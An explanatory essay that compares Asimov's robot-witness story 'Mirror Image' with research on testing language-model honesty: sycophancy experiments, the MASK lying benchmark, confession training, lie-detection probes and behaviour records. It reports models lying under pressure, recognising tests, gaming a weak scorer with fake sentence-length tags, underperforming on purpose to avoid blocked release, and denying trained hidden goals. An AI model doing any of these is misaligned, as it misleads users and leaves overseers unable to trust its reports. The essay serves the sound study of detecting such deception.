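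It requires the judge to know how large the two valuations are, though not whose is whose, and Hagiwara and Yonekura (2023) note in *King Solomon's dilemma* that each woman must also know the other's. Later designs relax this, but people still have to work out what their rival will do. Hagiwara and Yonekura tested two such designs on 80 students in Tokyo, pairing players who valued a prize differently. In both, a player who alone asked for an auction got the prize free, and if both asked, each paid a fee and they bid. In theory both designs give the prize to the right player, but in the experiment this happened more often with a steadily rising price than with sealed bids. The economist Richard Holden adds in Open Forum's *The economic wisdom of King Solomon* that mechanisms in which people speak in turn may fail if they are even slightly unsure of what the others know.

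The assumption about value is also disputable. Guha (2014), in *Reinterpreting King Solomon's Problem*, argues that the false mother acts from malice, since she would rather have the boy killed than see her rival keep him. She may not value him for his own sake and still fight hard to take him from his mother. In a sealed-bid auction, a claimant with enough malice would outbid the mother.

Glazer and Ma's rules give the prize to whoever values it more, which helps only if that person is also the rightful owner. On the *Eta Carina*, Humboldt wanted one last triumph and had little time left to find another, while Sabbat could expect centuries of further discoveries. If ambition made Humboldt value the credit more than Sabbat did, the rules would have awarded the discovery to Humboldt, who stole it.

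## What the case suggests about checking an AI system's honesty

Baley did not know how often an honest robot goes into stasis under pressure, or how often a lying one does, so he could not tell what R. Preston's stasis meant. Anyone checking whether an AI system is honest needs the same kind of figures, and researchers have begun to collect them. These researchers work mostly with language models, programs such as ChatGPT and Claude that learn to write replies by training on large amounts of text.

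An investigator can question a machine witness, examine its internal workings, or compare its account with an independent record. Baley could only question the robots, because both owners refused to let them be examined and he had no record of the conversation.

### Questioning the witness

R. Idda changed its testimony after a speech that contained no facts about who had explained the idea. Language models also change their answers when a user merely doubts them. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave multiple-choice questions to four small models that anyone can download. Lee challenged each answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and let the model write a reply of up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering again. The models abandoned 3.6–19.7% of their right answers and corrected 33.7–49.6% of their wrong ones, depending on the model and the questions.

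Because Lee knew the right answers, we can use these rates to judge how strong a piece of evidence a change of answer is. On one set of questions, the model Qwen3-4B was right 66% of the time at first. It then changed 13.6% of its right answers to wrong ones, about 9% of all the questions, and corrected 43.2% of its wrong answers, about 15% of all the questions. So about 62% of its changes between right and wrong answers were corrections. When replies were limited to 96 tokens, only about 43% were.

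The wording of the challenge also affects how often a model changes its answer. In experiments from *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking only "Are you sure?" changed 4–11% of answers, while a user's false counter-claim reversed 13–27.5% of initially correct judgements.

Two models can also change their answers for different reasons. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven leading models, with and without a line of disagreement from the user, to subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. They also gave six of the models arithmetic problems. When the user was fairly confident of the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often reworked the problem, and it abandoned wrong answers about 51 percentage points more often than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing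 any new working, and it abandoned right answers about 16 points more often than wrong ones. A changed answer alone therefore doesn't show whether a model has corrected a mistake or given in to the user.

These experiments concern mistakes, not lies. To identify a lie, the examiner must know what the witness believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) built a test of 1,500 situations that each give a model a reason to misstate a fact. They separately ask the model about the same fact three times without any pressure, adding two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If these neutral answers agree, they treat them as the model's belief and count a statement under pressure that contradicts them as a lie, but they don't count evasions as lies. Ten leading models of early 2025 lied in 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2) of the situations. Models trained with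 more computing power knew more facts but were no more honest.

MASK lets an examiner question the same witness when it has no reason to lie, which Baley could not do. Any question he asked R. Preston about the conversation put Humboldt's reputation at stake. Ren and colleagues also checked their method by asking GPT-4o, in a follow-up that removed the pressure to lie, whether its earlier statement was true. Its answers agreed with their labels in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly lied or clearly been honest.

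The method assumes that the model takes the situation seriously. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, tried a MASK prompt in which a guard at a secret White House facility must tell the President whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that everything was secure, but it wrote this as a scene from a story that described the guard's rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would label the answer a lie, though an actor who speaks false lines is not lying. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher, a guess it seldom made about prompts from real applications. If a model can recognise a test, its honesty in the test may be weak evidence of its honesty elsewhere.

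### Making a confession pay

The thief's robot could not tell the truth without ruining its master. A similar conflict can arise when a language model is trained using a scoring program, because training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. If admitting a shortcut lowers the score, training makes the model more likely to hide it.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove this conflict. The company trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its main answer with a report listing the instructions it should have followed, whether it followed them, and what it was unsure about. A separate reward depends only on the report's honesty and never affects the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. Humboldt and Sabbat's offers not to press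 charges gave a weaker incentive, because a thief who confessed would still have lost credit for the discovery.

The reward could still favour a false report if the scorer is easy to fool. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect honest reports to earn more reward. Suppose a programming task is so hard that a real solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50% chance of fooling them. The trick then earns more reward on average. In the report, a false denial might also fool the scorer half the time, but a model that cheated can easily show how it did so. Honesty earns more reward on average whenever the scorer is more likely to accept a true admission than a false denial.

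An experiment with a deliberately weak scorer supports this. The model had to write sentences of exact lengths, but the scorer was bad at counting, so the model learned to fool it by putting "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words. The same scorer judged the model's reports, yet these became more accurate during training, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. Across OpenAI's tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases on average.

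Most of the missing confessions came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. More worryingly, on a test in which a high score would stop the model from being released, Barak and colleagues found that confessions seemed to get worse with training. In most of these failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to keep its score down. They also warn that a model may honestly confess to only the things people think to ask about.

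The argument would fail for a model that could predict which denials the scorer would accept, since *d* could then rise as high as *t*. But leaving honesty out of the reward is also risky. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles and rewarded only correct solutions. The 20 versions solved similar shares of the puzzles (34% to 49%) but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures.

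### Reading internal activity

Baley wanted a robopsychologist to examine the robots. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a probe, a small program that looks for signs of lying in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it processes text. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, train one type of probe in five steps:

1. They instruct the model either to be honest or to lie, and ask which country a famous city is in.
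2. They keep only the questions that the model answers correctly without such an instruction, so that they know which answers are lies.
3. They ask the model whether it lied in its last message, and save the activations at the point where it answers yes or no.
4. They fit a formula that separates the activations that follow lies from those that follow honest answers. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total indicates a lie.
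5. They set the threshold for an alarm so that the probe flags only 1% of ordinary replies, and then test it on new examples.

A probe can pick up any difference between the two sets of examples it is trained on, including one unrelated to lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and finds that they differ most in their training examples. A probe that works on one kind of lie may therefore miss another.

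Kretschmar and colleagues created LIARS' BENCH (2025) to test detectors on several kinds of lie. In one part, the prompt tells the model to deceive. According to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a reply in this part counts as a lie if the model gets a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right. Another part asks for dangerous knowledge, which gives the model its own reason to answer falsely. In a third, the model has been trained further to hold a secret belief about the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues report that two leading types of detector, a probe and a method based on unrelated follow-up questions, did little better than chance in many parts of the benchmark.

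Their own results show a similar gap. They score detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies cleared, where guessing scores 0.5. When prompts told the models to lie, three detectors had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85. The researchers then trained 13 models to have a hidden habit, such as doing badly on maths questions in English, and to deny it. The scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.65 on these denials. Baley also expected an ordered lie to behave differently from one a robot told on its own judgement, but he had no examples of either to compare with R. Preston's.

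Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) have since done much better in *Telling FIBS*, using more complex probes and 163,016 examples. One of their experiments closely resembles "Mirror Image". Two models deny having the same hidden goal, and only one of the denials is true. Once the models' written reasoning is removed, nothing in the conversations shows which denial is false. Yet for a randomly chosen pair of one true and one false denial, the probe scores the false one higher 99.5% of the time. If R. Idda and R. Preston had been two such models, Baley could have accused the owner of the one with the higher score and almost always been right.

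But the result depends on the model. Among eight models with hidden goals, the corresponding figure was above 90% for five, but only 63% for one that did badly at maths on purpose. That model's figure rose to 93% when the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, so it may not have been aware of its habit before. Across the eight models, simply measuring how likely the model was to admit a lie rather than deny it worked about as well as the probe.

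This uncertainty about what a model knows affects every test of a detector. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deception. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so by reflex, without trying to make Alice believe anything. A prompt can also change what a model believes. After telling Gemini that it was another model, Qwen, they found it very hard to convince it otherwise. In an early version of the dangerous-knowledge test, the user says that a correct answer will help to build a biological weapon. The model Gemma 3 often gave a wrong answer and immediately explained that it was trying to disrupt the plan, which suggests that it was not trying to deceive the user.

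Hollinsworth and colleagues had the same difficulty with a model they trained to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with users of the free service. The probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of those to free users. Either the probe missed nearly all the lies to free users, or those denials were honest because the model had no goal of steering free users.

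To choose between the two readings of R. Preston's stasis, Baley would have needed to compare it with the behavior of other robots under similar orders and pressures, whose truthfulness he could check by other means. A lie detector for language models likewise needs to be calibrated on known lies of the kind it has to catch.

### Comparing the account with a record

An independent record can expose a false statement without anyone working out what the witness believes. In *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, Salvini, Pattinson and colleagues consider robots as witnesses to accidents, such as a care robot in the home of an older woman who is found unconscious. The law does not let a robot testify, but a court might accept its spoken explanation as another way of presenting its stored data. They warn that an explanation produced afterwards may not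 match the decision the robot made. Investigators should therefore always be able to extract the raw data from a recorder.

A survey asked people about a girl called Molly, whom a driverless car hits when nobody is watching. Most respondents wanted the car to store facts such as the time and place of the collision, whether and when it recognised a human, and whether it tried to avoid her. About 73% expected a ban on driving software that could not recall this information.

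A recording of the mathematicians' conversation on the *Eta Carina* would have shown who explained the idea to whom, and Baley would not have needed a theory of stasis. But it would have left open whether Humboldt later ordered R. Preston to lie, and whether the robot lied to obey him or to protect him.

Salvini and colleagues point out that establishing why an aviation accident happened takes an investigation as well as the flight recorder's data. Someone has to interpret the data, and the machine's designers may have had purposes other than recording what happened. A carmaker might set a drowsiness alarm to go off at the slightest sign, to reduce its own liability, and a court could then mistake the alarm for proof that the driver was falling asleep. Challenging such evidence takes experts, whom many defendants cannot afford. Sometimes only the manufacturer can explain the system, and the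 manufacturer may be a party to the case.

Records can also help calibrate lie detectors. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes on statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation, such as the output of a program the model had run, so the conversation itself proves each statement false.

A model's written reasoning resembles a record, but it is not independent evidence because the model itself writes it. When Cooney and colleagues had a second model read this reasoning to detect lies that models had been trained to tell, the second model scored 0.82, higher than any other detector. But they had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief, which made the second model's task easier. Smith and colleagues add that written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and that future models may learn to keep deception out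 of it.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Baley can reason from the Three Laws to what a robot will probably do, even if he does it badly. Language models have no built-in, ranked Laws. Their behaviour depends on training, and Feng and colleagues' 20 versions of one model show how much that behaviour can vary. Nobody can deduce from a few principles which lies a model will tell or which will be hard to get it to drop.

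Language models also do not go into stasis when they lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied false denials that read just like the true ones, and found a difference only by comparing many examples.

But researchers can return a model to the same starting point as often as they like. Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 replays, whereas Baley got one interview with each robot, and R. Preston's ended in stasis. If Baley could have restarted both robots and given each both speeches, he might have learned whether the stasis came from the robot or from the argument.
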